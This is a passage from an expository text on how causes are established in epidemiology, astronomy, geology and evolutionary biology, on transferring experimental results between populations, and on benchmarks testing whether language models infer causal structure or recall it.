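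National trends gave mixed evidence at first. Doll and Hill admitted that lung-cancer deaths had risen much faster than tobacco consumption. Fisher conceded that genes could not explain the rise, but argued that smoking could not either, since cancer was rising faster in men while smoking was rising faster in women. Fisher ignored the delay between starting to smoke and developing cancer. Doll and Hill had noted that most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently started. If smoking was the cause, women's rates would rise decades after men's, and they did. In 1987 lung cancer overtook breast cancer as a cause of death among American women. US cigarette consumption per adult had peaked in 1963, and men's lung-cancer death rate peaked around 1990.

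The link with smoking also varies with the type of tumour and its place in the body. In Kreyberg's *Lung Cancer and Tobacco Smoking in Norway*, patients with one group of lung tumours smoked far more than the general population, while patients with the other group, mainly adenocarcinomas, smoked about the same amount as the general population. Later studies linked adenocarcinoma to smoking as well, though less strongly. Pipe and cigar smokers, who seldom inhale, get much less lung cancer than cigarette smokers but about as much cancer of the mouth and throat. This pattern fits a cause that acts where the smoke goes. To explain it, a gene would have to raise the risk of different cancers depending on what its carriers chose to smoke.

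Identical twins provide the most direct test of Fisher's gene. They share all their inherited genes, so if a gene were responsible, the twin who smoked and the twin who didn't would have the same rate of lung cancer. In 2017 Jacob Hjelmborg and co-authors studied Nordic twin pairs in which one twin had smoked and the other never had. Among identical pairs, the smokers' rate of lung cancer was 5.4 times their twins' rate, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 14. Among fraternal pairs it was 5.0 times.

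### The verdict of 1964 and Hill's viewpoints

A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the committee had 25 case-control studies, with a summary odds ratio of 5.43, and seven cohort studies, in which smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers (4.9 to 20.2 times in individual cohorts). The committee rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no excess deaths, because they compared the company's workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and did not record which workers smoked.

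Hill then generalized the reasoning in a 1965 address, listing nine viewpoints from which to judge whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy. Hill (1965) illustrated strength with an early count from Snow's cholera study, which found 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the company with polluted water and 5 per 10,000 supplied by the other.

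Several of Hill's nine viewpoints address rival explanations. Temporality counts against reverse causation, strength limits how much a hidden common cause can explain, and consistency makes chance or a flaw in one study a less likely explanation. Hill said that none of the nine could prove causation and none was indispensable. He was right to be cautious, as specificity shows. The 1950 study found no link between smoking and other diseases, which seemed to support causation, but the cohort studies later linked smoking to heart disease and several other cancers. Critics took these further links as a sign of bias, although smoke contains thousands of chemicals and there was little reason to expect it to harm only one organ.

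### The gene that geneticists found

In 2008 three research groups found variants on chromosome 15 that were associated with lung cancer. The variants are near CHRNA5, a gene that codes for part of a receptor that responds to nicotine. Each copy of the risk variant is associated with about one extra cigarette a day among smokers and about 1.3 times the odds of lung cancer.

Fisher was therefore right that a gene can influence both smoking and lung cancer. But the variant mainly affects how much smokers smoke and has little influence on whether people smoke. It is about equally common among smokers and non-smokers, so by Cornfield's inequality it can explain almost none of the ninefold difference in lung cancer between them. Large studies also found little or no extra risk in carriers who had never smoked, which suggests that the variant acts mostly by exposing carriers to more smoke. One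 extra cigarette a day seems too little to raise the odds by 30%, but measurements of nicotine by-products suggest that carriers also take in more smoke from each cigarette. If that is the whole explanation, the variant is a genetic instrument for smoking, and its link to cancer supports the theory Fisher opposed, that smoking causes lung cancer. The statistics blog StatsChat (2013) reports that studies of twins and of measured genotypes found genetic differences too small to explain the association between smoking and lung cancer.

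### How much depended on experiments

No researcher assigned people to smoke, but experiments on other parts of the question began early.

| First reported | What the experimenters assigned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Cigarette tar in a solvent, or the solvent alone, painted on the skin of mice | Skin cancer in 44% of the mice given tar and in none of the others |
| 1970 | Cigarette smoke, through a hole in the windpipe, to beagles | Lung tumours in dogs that smoked heavily |
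| 1978 | Advice to stop smoking, or no advice, to 1,445 British men | After 20 years, 11% fewer lung cancers with advice, well within chance |
| 1996 | A breakdown product of benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in smoke, to human cells | DNA damage at the points in the p53 gene where lung tumours often have mutations |
| 2005 | A programme to help people quit, or usual care, to 5,887 North American smokers | After 14.5 years, 15% fewer deaths with the programme; the difference in lung-cancer deaths was within chance |

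Doll and Hill called smoking an important factor in lung cancer in 1950, when arsenic was the only carcinogen known in tobacco smoke and the mouse experiment was still three years away. The animal evidence was available by the time of Cornfield's review and the Surgeon General's committee. Fisher's gene could not explain the tumours in the mice, because researchers chose which mice to paint with tar, but the experiments could not show that the smoke people inhale is enough to cause cancer in human lungs. The animal results were also inconsistent, as critics pointed out. The experiments made a causal mechanism plausible, but estimates of the size of the effect in people came entirely from observation.

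The human trials came more than a decade after the verdict and were weak tests, because they assigned people to receive help with quitting, not to smoke or abstain. In the 2005 trial, about 22% of the people in the programme quit and stayed off cigarettes for five years, compared with 5% of the others, so most people in both groups kept smoking. Governments that waited for a trial to show that quitting reduces lung cancer would still have been waiting forty years after the Surgeon General's report.

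DNA studies added a different kind of evidence, because the mutations in a tumour can indicate what caused it. In 2016 Ludmil Alexandrov and co-authors estimated that smoking a pack a day for a year produces about 150 mutations in each lung cell. Many of them form a pattern that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in smoke, also produces in laboratory cells. Researchers can collect tumours from smokers without intervening, but they needed an experiment to connect the pattern to the chemical.

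The observational evidence was passive in the sense that nobody assigned smoking, but much of it did not exist until researchers collected it. The hospital files of 1947 alone would have provided much weaker evidence. One man whose notes described him as a non-smoker told the interviewer that he had smoked very heavily until a few years before. Doll and Hill had to choose the controls, write the questions and interview 50 patients a second time to check how reliable their answers were.

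### What does not carry over to other questions

Most suspected causes have far smaller effects than smoking. Under Cornfield's inequality, a hidden cause that fully explains a risk ratio of 1.3 must be at least 1.3 times as common among the exposed, and differences in income, diet or exercise can easily be that large. Vandenbroucke warns against dismissing every small ratio, since a small association may still be causal. Such an association needs more support from other kinds of evidence.

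A weak association has misled lung cancer researchers. Observational studies repeatedly found less lung cancer among people who ate more beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots and leafy vegetables. In 1994 a trial of 29,133 Finnish male smokers found 18% more lung cancer among those given beta-carotene pills, and an American trial soon found a similar increase. People who ate more vegetables probably differed in other ways, including how much they smoked. Pills may also act differently from food, but the observational studies did not reveal the harm.

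Dose was unusually easy to measure because cigarettes can be counted and many people smoke roughly the same number every day for decades. The 50 patients whom Doll and Hill interviewed twice often gave somewhat different amounts, but these errors were too small to hide a gradient in which the heaviest smokers had about thirty times the risk of non-smokers. Diet and air pollution are harder to measure over a lifetime, and errors of the same relative size could hide the much weaker gradients that researchers expect from them.

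Finally, millions of people quit smoking, at different ages and often because of the research itself. Their quitting was the closest thing to an intervention in the human data, and their risk of lung cancer fell. Other exposures may not allow this kind of comparison. People can't undo a childhood infection or change where they were born, and when a whole population is exposed at once, there may be no unexposed group.

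## Causal knowledge in astronomy, geology and evolutionary biology

Researchers on smoking could interview patients, follow people who quit and paint tar on mice. Astronomers cannot do this with stars, and geologists and evolutionary biologists often study events that ended millions of years ago. Scientists in all three fields still know many causes with great confidence, though some of their questions remain as unresolved as the one about the walking table.

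### Laboratory laws inside the Sun

In the Sun's core, hydrogen nuclei fuse into helium. Nobody can visit the core, but physicists have measured most of the reactions by firing nuclei at one another in accelerators. The first reaction, the fusion of two protons, is too rare to observe in a laboratory, so they calculate its rate from a theory tested on other reactions. In the 1960s John Bahcall combined these rates with the Sun's mass, age, brightness and composition to predict how many neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, should reach the Earth.

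Raymond Davis counted solar neutrinos using 380,000 litres of dry-cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine. Neutrinos occasionally turned chlorine atoms in the fluid into argon. John Bahcall's solar model predicted about three argon atoms every two days, but over some 25 years Davis found an average of about one every two days.

There were two main explanations for the shortfall. One was that the Sun's core was cooler than Bahcall thought. Most of the neutrinos Davis could detect come from a rare reaction whose rate rises with roughly the 24th power of the temperature, so a core 4 or 5% cooler would produce a third as many. The other was that the Sun produced the predicted number, but two thirds of them changed on the way to Earth into types that Davis's chlorine detector could not detect. His count depended on the number produced multiplied by the share still detectable, so counting for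 longer could not show which explanation was right.

The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada used 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, in which one reaction responds only to the type of neutrino the Sun makes and another responds equally to all types. In 2002 its researchers reported 1.76 million neutrinos of the Sun's own type per square centimetre per second, and 5.09 million of all types. The solar model predicted a total of 5.05 million. The same year, a Japanese experiment called KamLAND counted antineutrinos from nuclear reactors of known output, typically 180 km away. It detected 54 where 87 were expected, a shortfall that could not be due to the Sun.

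Experiments measured the reaction rates and the detectors' responses, and provided the final check with neutrinos from reactors. The solar data also led to a correction in laboratory physics, whose standard theory had assumed that neutrinos have no mass and cannot change type.

### A planet found by its pull

By the 1840s the planet Uranus was more than an arcminute from its calculated position. Some astronomers wondered whether gravity weakened differently at great distances, and others suspected an unseen planet. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was exact and worked out where a planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. He wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin, who found Neptune on 23 September 1846, within one degree of the predicted place. A modified law of gravity could also have fitted the motion of Uranus, but it gave no reason to expect a planet at that spot.

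Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position in the sky more accurately than its distance or mass. He put its average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's and its mass at about 36 Earths, but the true figures are 30 and 17. A heavy planet far away disturbs Uranus in much the same way as a lighter one closer in, so the errors in Uranus's predicted positions constrained the direction of the pull more tightly than the distance or mass of the planet causing it.

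Le Verrier repeated his 1846 argument in 1859, when he found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law predicted. He proposed one or more unseen bodies closer to the Sun, and astronomers searched for decades without finding them. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century by changing the law. In both cases, only the search for the predicted object revealed which assumption was wrong.

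Experiments mattered less for the law of gravitation than in the solar case. Isaac Newton had used pendulums to show that gravity accelerates gold, wood, salt and other materials equally, and in 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls. But most of the evidence for the law's exact form came from passive observation of planets and moons.

### Many traces of one impact

In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported that a thin layer of clay near Gubbio, Italy, contained about 30 times as much iridium as the rock around it. The layer marks the end of the Cretaceous period, when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. The team had hoped to use the slow fall of meteorite dust to estimate how long the clay took to settle, but the clay held far too much iridium for this to work. Clay of the same age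 had 160 times the background level in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. The team proposed that an asteroid about 10 km wide had struck the Earth.

They ruled out a nearby supernova because the clay lacked the plutonium that one would have left. Volcanoes were harder to exclude, since enormous eruptions were occurring in India at about that time and some volcanic gases also carry iridium. In 1984 Bruce Bohor and co-authors examined the layer in Montana and found quartz grains crossed by several sets of parallel fractures. Geologists knew such grains from impact craters and nuclear test sites, and laboratory shocks produce them at around 100,000 atmospheres, a pressure that eruptions do not reach. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and co-authors identified a buried crater about 180 km wide at Chicxulub, in Mexico. Later dating placed the impact within about 30,000 years of the extinction.

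The philosopher Carol Cleland takes this as a model of how historical science works. In a 2012 essay for SERC, an American site for teaching the earth sciences, she describes how researchers propose several rival explanations for puzzling traces, then look for a "smoking gun", a further trace that one of them explains better than the others. Laboratory work helps sharpen and interpret faded traces. In the impact case, researchers detected iridium at a few parts per billion by irradiating samples in a reactor, and established in the laboratory what makes quartz fracture that way.

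Cleland (2013), in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*, rejects the view that historical research is inferior because researchers cannot rerun events such as the end of the Cretaceous. Her reason is an *asymmetry of overdetermination*. An event usually leaves many more traces than are needed to infer it. An eruption spreads ash over thousands of square kilometres, and a few outcrops are enough to establish that it happened. But to predict the eruption, a geologist would need to know nearly everything about the magma and the rock above it, because one overlooked crack could change the outcome.

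The asymmetry also supports attributing a surprising coincidence, such as the iridium in Italy, Denmark and New Zealand, to a common cause. Cleland acknowledges in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* that other philosophers doubt this principle. Elliott Sober's counterexample is that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both risen for centuries without a common cause. His objection doesn't apply to the impact case, because any two steadily rising quantities are correlated, whereas the iridium spikes sharply at the same moment everywhere.

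### When traces decay

Derek Turner argued in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that cases in which the evidence fits rival hypotheses equally well are more common in historical than in experimental science. Experimenters can produce new evidence, but palaeontologists have only what survived, and well-established theories of decay imply that much has been lost. Turner's favourite example was the colour of dinosaurs, since he held that pigment rarely fossilizes.

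Five years later, researchers compared the shapes of microscopic pigment bodies in fossil feathers with those in living birds and concluded that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had a tail with chestnut and pale stripes. This weakens the example, but the argument still holds because these bodies record only some pigments and most dinosaurs left no feathers or skin. Cleland's asymmetry makes it likely that a large event left enough traces somewhere, but not that any given detail did.

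Currie (2020), in *Stepping Forwards by Looking Back*, argues that underdetermination is a poor way to describe the difficulty, because much depends on how scientists generate, curate and manage data. The Chicxulub crater supports his argument. The Mexican oil company Pemex drilled into it in the early 1950s and mistook the melted rock for volcanic rock. Evidence of the impact had survived for 66 million years, but it went unrecognized for decades after it was collected.

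The geological evidence for an asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous is stronger than the evidence that the impact caused the mass extinction. Volcanic eruptions in India overlapped with the extinction, and the end of the Cretaceous happened only once, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Comparison with other impacts helps somewhat. One in Siberia about 36 million years ago left a crater some 100 km wide and was not followed by a mass extinction, but it was much smaller than the end-Cretaceous impact. Most specialists think the end-Cretaceous impact was the main cause of the extinction, and their best evidence is the sudden disappearance of plankton at the iridium layer.

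### Natural experiments at sea and on an island

In 1961 Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff published a map of the sea floor off western North America that showed long parallel stripes where the magnetic field was slightly stronger or weaker. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews explained such stripes two years later. Molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and then moves away on both sides. Because the field reverses from time to time, the rock forms stripes magnetized in opposite directions.

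In the early 1950s Japanese physicists heated a lava from Mount Haruna and found that it magnetized itself against the surrounding field as it cooled. If many minerals did this, a rock with reversed magnetization would not be evidence that the Earth's field had reversed. Geologists then dated lavas on several continents, using a radioactive decay rate measured in the laboratory. They found that rocks of the same age nearly always had the same polarity, which the mineral explanation could not account for.

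The dates from land could also be used to predict the magnetic pattern of the sea floor. The most recent reversal happened about 780,000 years ago, so a floor moving away from its ridge at 4.5 cm a year should change polarity 35 km from the ridge on either side, and one moving at 1 cm a year should change after 8 km. Earlier reversals should appear at distances proportional to their ages. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published a magnetic profile across a ridge in the southern Pacific that matched the sequence on land and was almost symmetrical about the ridge. Neither the match nor the symmetry would be expected from currents in the crust or bands of different rock.

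The reversals work as a natural experiment because the Earth's core produces them independently of what happens on the sea floor. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, agrees that much of geology fits Cleland's description. But he objects that some of it involves no search for a smoking gun, and that she plays down prediction only by defining it too narrowly. The sea-floor case seems to support him.

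Evolutionary biologists have used droughts in the same way. Peter and Rosemary Grant measured and ringed the medium ground finches on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. In 1977 almost no rain fell, the small seeds ran out, and about 85% of the birds died. Average beak depth was 9.4 mm before the drought and nearly 10 mm among the survivors, who could crack larger seeds. The next generation also had deeper beaks than the generation before the drought. Small seeds became plentiful after the very wet year of 1983, and selection favoured smaller beaks.

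Offspring might resemble their parents because they grow up in the same place, rather than through inheritance. James Smith and André Dhondt tested this by swapping young song sparrows between nests. They reported in 1980 that the birds grew up to resemble their true parents and not their foster parents.

### One family tree, infinitely many histories

Biologists can reconstruct a dated family tree of living species from their DNA, and many have used such trees to estimate how often species split and died out. *Five Statistical Questions about the Tree of Life* (2013) calls the calculation routine for a model in which both rates are constant. In 2020 Stilianos Louca and Matthew Pennell showed that if the rates may vary over time, infinitely many histories of the two rates fit any such tree equally well.

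Let τ be time before the present, λ(τ) the rate at which each species splits and μ(τ) the rate at which each dies out. Suppose the tree includes every living species. The probability of the tree then depends only on today's splitting rate and on

λ − μ + (1/λ) · dλ/dτ

at each past time. To construct a rival history, choose any extinction rate μ* you like, and solve this equation for the splitting rate λ* that leaves the expression unchanged and has the same value today. Here are three histories that agree on both, with rates per species per million years:

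| | Splitting rate 20 million years ago | 10 million years ago | Today | Extinction rate | Hidden splits on a 20-million-year branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady turnover | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| No extinction | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy extinction | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.9 |

If species split and die out at steady rates, a family tree of living species has many recent branches and fewer old ones, because young species have had little time to die out. The tree would show the same pattern if no species died out and splitting had recently sped up, so the two histories are hard to tell apart. *Parameter Identifiability of a Multitype Pure-Birth Model of Speciation* (2022) notes an earlier argument that one can set extinction to zero and adjust the splitting rate without changing the distribution of trees.

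Several replies restrict which histories are allowed. If both rates are constant, today's splitting rate gives λ and the expression then gives μ. In 2022 Brandon Legried and Jonathan Terhorst proved that rates which change in a limited number of steps can also be identified. The theorem is correct, but a rate with many small steps can closely approximate the no-extinction history, so a finite tree will often not be enough to distinguish it from steady turnover. Hélène Morlon and co-authors replied that biologists compare a few hypotheses that they have reasons to consider, and can prefer the simpler ones. Most science proceeds this way, but biologists are then using simplicity to choose between histories that fit the tree equally well. Louca and Pennell suggest estimating the combinations of rates that all the matching histories share.

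Other kinds of data would help. Fossils are direct evidence that species died out. *Information on hidden birth events restores identifiability in phylodynamic inference* (2026) proves that the rates become unique if one also knows the number of *hidden* splits along the branches. A split is hidden if one of its two lines left no living descendants. The last column of the table gives the average number of hidden splits for each history. Counting them would require each split to leave a mark in the surviving line, such as a burst of genetic change, and biologists disagree about how common such bursts are.

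### Black holes and their galaxies

Most large galaxies have a giant black hole at the centre, and its mass is closely correlated with the spread in the speeds of the surrounding stars, called the velocity dispersion. Galaxies might control how fast their black holes grow, or energy from gas falling into the black holes might heat the galaxies' gas and stop it forming stars. Since 2023, several groups have applied the graph-recovery methods described earlier to investigate the direction of causation.

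Pasquato, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Causa prima*, analyzed 83 galaxies, mostly old ones with little gas. Assuming no hidden common causes, they used the PC algorithm and found that velocity dispersion and central density cause black hole mass. This result held in all ten runs that each left out a random tenth of the galaxies. When they allowed for hidden common causes, they could not determine whether these links were causal or confounded, but they could rule out black hole mass as a cause of velocity dispersion or central density.

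Jin, Pasquato and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Discovery in Astrophysics*, scored all 1,138,779,265 loop-free graphs on seven variables for 101 galaxies, grouped by shape. Graphs with an arrow from velocity dispersion to black hole mass had a combined probability of 78% for the 35 elliptical galaxies and 22% for the 28 spirals. Before seeing any data, the probability was 29%. They suggest that black holes influence spirals by heating the gas these galaxies still have, whereas ellipticals have lost their gas and grow by merging, which also enlarges their black holes.

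The evidence for spirals is weaker than these percentages suggest. In the best-fitting equivalence class for spirals, the black hole has undirected links to four galaxy properties. It may cause all four, or cause three of them and be an effect of the fourth, which makes five arrangements. The data fit all five equally well, and the method gives them equal probability. The black hole causes any particular property in four of the five, so the method favours it as the cause only because more of the graphs have it in that role. The data do exclude two properties both causing the black hole's mass, because that would create a collider. Such colliders do appear in the ellipticals, which is why the arrows there point into the black hole.

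Davis, More and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reversal in the M•–σ0 Relation*, tested the idea on 55 simulated galaxies that they could follow through time. The arrow from black hole mass to velocity dispersion had a probability of 58% in galaxies still forming stars and 18% in those that had stopped. In the second group, the favoured direction changed around the peak of star formation. However, the simulation's programmers had built in heating by black holes and tuned it to reproduce the observed relations, so the agreement with observations is better evidence about the method than about how real galaxies work.

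Davis and colleagues also argue that black holes in the early universe are about a hundred times lighter than astronomers think, because estimates of their mass assume the wrong causal direction. The causal direction alone doesn't imply lower masses. If black holes shape young galaxies, the relation that predicts a galaxy's properties from its black hole may carry over to the early universe. Inferring a black hole's mass from its galaxy also requires knowing how common black holes of each mass were at that time, which is in dispute.

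A larger sample does not remove the ambiguity. In *The causal structure of galactic astrophysics*, Desmond and Ramsey (2025) considered the earlier samples too small and analysed 445,763 galaxies, though without black hole masses. Their method allows for hidden causes and was about 90% accurate on simulated data. It oriented some links, such as from stellar mass to brightness, but left the directions of those among shape, mass and star formation undetermined. It also drew an arrow from a galaxy's distance to its mass, although moving a galaxy farther away would not change its mass. Desmond and Ramsey recognize that this arrow arises because faint, distant galaxies are missing from the catalogue.

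### What made the successes possible

The successful cases involved few strong causes. The Sun and the known planets accounted for the position of Uranus to within an arcminute or two, so even a small error stood out. Velocity dispersion predicts a black hole's mass only to within a factor of about two in elliptical galaxies and nearly five in spirals, according to figures that Jin and colleagues quote. Many weak or unrecorded causes could account for that much scatter.

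The laws were also stable across settings. Nuclei behave in the Sun as they do in an accelerator, and cooling rock is magnetized in the same way on land and under the sea. Researchers could therefore apply experimental results to places where they could not experiment. This stability was an assumption, and Mercury's orbit showed that it could fail. Researchers could detect the departure from Newton's law only because the law gave exact predictions.

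Finally, no one chooses the causes that act on planets and rocks. Doctors may prescribe a drug mainly to the patients it suits, as in the clinic example, but Neptune's orbit was not chosen for its effect on Uranus. In these sciences, selection usually comes from the observer, who sees bright galaxies more easily than faint ones, and astronomers can often calculate how much that distorts a sample.

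These conditions are not always enough. Species do not choose to go extinct, and the equations for speciation and extinction are simple, but the DNA of living species contains no direct record of the lineages that ended.

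## Learning causes from a written record that includes experiments

Astronomers and geologists relied on experiments that other people had done in laboratories. The written record contains many experiments too. Journals report trials and laboratory results, accident reports describe what broke after an engineer changed a part, and code archives show what a program printed before and after somebody edited a line. Someone who reads all this sets no variables herself, but she has the results from people who did. If an honest trial report gives the survival rates with and without a drug, she knows those two interventional probabilities as well as the doctors who ran the trial do. The causal hierarchy theorem's gap between seeing and doing concerns people who have only passive observations, and she also has experimental results.

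Code is especially informative because a deterministic program can run on the same input with and without an edit. This shows both outcomes for the same case, which no drug trial can do. Accident reports are usually weaker evidence, because a bridge that fell may differ from the bridges still standing in many ways that nobody assigned at random.

A reader can also combine experiments. In the earlier example, walking improves sleep only by exposing people to daylight. If one study assigned walking and measured daylight exposure, and another assigned daylight and measured sleep, a reader could multiply the two effects to get the effect of walking on sleep, although neither study recorded both walking and sleep. This assumes that nothing unrecorded influences both daylight and sleep, and that the two studies examined the same kind of people.

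### Moving a result to another population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles and ask what the same treatment would do in New York, where people are older. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 among the young and 0.3 among the old. If 80% of trial participants are young, the average effect in the trial is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. If 30% of New Yorkers are young, the average effect there should be 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24.

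With a star marking New York and z standing for age, the general formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z).

It follows in three steps:

1. Split New Yorkers by age: P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | do(x)).
2. Assume that people of the same age respond alike in both cities, so the trial supplies the first factor.
3. The treatment cannot change anyone's age, so the second factor is P*(z), which a census supplies.

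The calculation doesn't use New York's own records of treatment and recovery, so hidden common causes that confound those records don't affect it. It also differs from the usual practice of averaging studies. If each city ran an equally large trial, the average of the two results would be 0.19, which is wrong for both cities.

The conclusion depends on step 2. Pearl and Bareinboim express this step with a *selection diagram*, a causal graph with an extra variable S that points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Here S points to age but not to recovery. If old New Yorkers commonly took another medicine that cancelled the treatment's effect, S would also have to point to recovery, and the true effect in New York would be 0.03 instead of 0.24.

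The formula can also fail when another variable is used in place of age. Suppose neither city recorded age but both recorded language proficiency, which has no influence on treatment or recovery. In Los Angeles, all the old people and none of the young are proficient. In New York, 70% of people are proficient. Weighting by proficiency gives 0.24 again, which is right if New Yorkers are older. But New York might have the same ages as Los Angeles, with five in eight of its young people already proficient, and then the effect there is 0.14. Choosing between these answers requires knowing why the cities differ, because, as Pearl and Bareinboim point out, the joint distribution of treatment, proficiency and recovery does not determine which is right.

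Some differences between the cities require another formula. Suppose the treatment lowers a blood marker less often in New York. In each city, 90% of treated people with a low marker recover, as do 40% of the other treated people. The marker is low in 80% of treated people in Los Angeles and 50% in New York. If nothing unrecorded links the marker to the choice of treatment or to recovery, treating everyone would lead 80% to recover in Los Angeles and 65% in New York. For New York, this formula weights the two recovery rates by how common each marker level is among New Yorkers who already take the treatment.

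In other cases no formula exists. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, give an example in which the trait that differs between the populations shares a hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose the cities differ in diet, and unrecorded wealth affects both diet and recovery. Diet is then a collider between city and wealth, so people with the same diet in the two cities differ in wealth, and the diet-specific results from one city do not hold in the other, however large the trial.

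*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that takes any selection diagram and returns a correct formula for transferring the result whenever one exists. Later work extended this to many studies, each with its own population and limited experiments. Combining the studies can identify an effect that no smaller subset of them identifies. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that the problem of generalizing experiments can be considered solved. This is fair for the mathematics, but the procedure requires a diagram of what differs between populations, and they acknowledge that the transfer can't be justified without such knowledge.

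An investigator unsure of the diagram can still calculate a range for the effect. If she trusts the Los Angeles result only for young people, the effect in New York lies between 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.67 and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73. Adding New York's passive records would halve the width. Park and Lee derive bounds of this kind from data gathered elsewhere and use them to decide which actions are still worth trying in the new setting.

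### What the record leaves out

Journals do not publish a fair sample of experiments. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and co-authors compared the published literature on 12 antidepressants with US Food and Drug Administration files covering 74 trials. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the agency judged positive. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that suggested success. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, while the agency judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

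Reading more does not correct this, because the results influenced what was published. Bareinboim and Pearl show that when inclusion in the data depends on both the treatment and the outcome, no method recovers the effect without stronger assumptions or outside data. Here the agency's files were the outside data, but many fields have no equivalent.

Published reports also omit details. Suppose the Los Angeles trial had reported only its average effect of 0.14 and the share of young participants. Many pairs of age-specific effects fit those figures, from −0.075 among the young and 1 among the old to 0.425 among the young and −1 among the old. The effect in New York could then be anything from −0.57 to 0.68, even though the trial was perfect. Sometimes researchers omit a detail because they don't know it matters. In 2014 Curt Hines and co-authors described how two American laboratories kept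 getting different results from the same kind of breast tissue, until they found that one stirred its samples and the other rocked them gently.

Finally, most possible interventions have never been tried. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs, and doctors have compared or combined the drugs in few of those pairs. Theory can sometimes fill a gap. For instance, a trial that randomizes diet can reveal the effect of cholesterol on heart disease, if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol and nothing unrecorded influences both cholesterol and the heart once diet is randomized. But in general, as the experiments on walking and daylight showed, the results of setting each of two variables alone do not determine the result of setting both.

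### Recalled causes and inferred causes

A language model trained on this record may answer a causal question correctly because the answer was in the record or because the model inferred it from data. For example, it can repeat the literature when asked whether smoking causes lung cancer. To test whether a model can infer causes from data, researchers have to keep it from relying on written answers.

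In 2023, Zhijing Jin and co-authors introduced a benchmark called Corr2Cause. Each question lists which of several variables, named only by letters, are correlated or independent, and asks whether a causal claim follows. Roy and Parbhoo (2026) report in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 29 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of valid claims that get a "yes".) A smaller model reached 92 after training on about 200,000 similar questions, but models trained this way did far worse when the variables were renamed. These scores are now old, and Roy and Parbhoo mention strong later results from reasoning models guided through the PC algorithm. Each question states every independence, so the task is a logic puzzle that a short program could solve exactly, as could a model able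 to write and run that program.

Other tests give the model meaningful variable names but no data. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses the Asia network, a standard example from 1988 with eight yes-or-no variables such as smoking, tuberculosis and breathlessness. GPT-5.2 scored nearly 1.00 on the paper's version of F1, which also penalizes uncertain answers. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.293 with names alone and 0.842 with descriptions that included causal hints. Most models produced too many links. Several, for instance, drew a direct arrow from smoking to breathlessness, although in the network smoking affects breathlessness only through disease.

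A perfect score on the Asia network is weak evidence that a model can discover causal structure. The network has been in textbooks and software for decades, and a model that receives no data can only be recalling or guessing. The improvement from richer descriptions partly reflects how well a model uses the hints in them. Patel and colleagues set out six dimensions for stress tests but ran all their experiments on this one small network.

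Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, tried to reduce the role of memorization by generating random graphs and matching them to pieces of CauseNet, a collection of cause-and-effect statements gathered from the web. A model is unlikely to have seen a whole graph, though it may have seen each statement in it. Li and Russo then simulated 5,000 cases from each graph and compared the F1 scores of three approaches.

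| Variables | Data alone | Language model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The language model alone did worse as the graphs grew, while the data-based method held steady. Combining them helped most on small graphs. Adding poor suggestions from the model lowered the score even when the statistical evidence was good. The suggestions were better on the familiar public networks, which Li and Russo say may reflect memorization. Their own test still favours the model somewhat, since another model wrote the variable descriptions after seeing the true graph. The suggestions came from a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a stronger one might do better.

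Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, conclude that an AI agent should never supply arrows, directions or constraints to a discovery algorithm. An arrow in the resulting graph could come from the data, from common belief in the training text, from the wording of the prompt or from a hallucination, and afterwards nobody could tell which. They would let agents check data, explain methods and run tools, and would let a human expert adopt an agent's suggestion as an explicit assumption. They illustrate this division of labour with a personality questionnaire that nearly 20,000 people answered, but they do not test whether this approach gives better graphs.

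The concern about provenance is right, but the rule seems too strict for a written record that includes many experiments. If a model recalls that a trial found an effect, and names the trial so that someone can check it, the trial is better evidence than any independence test on passive data. A causal arrow that the model proposes without a source is not evidence of that kind, however often the model repeats it.

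### A claimed proof that language models must fail

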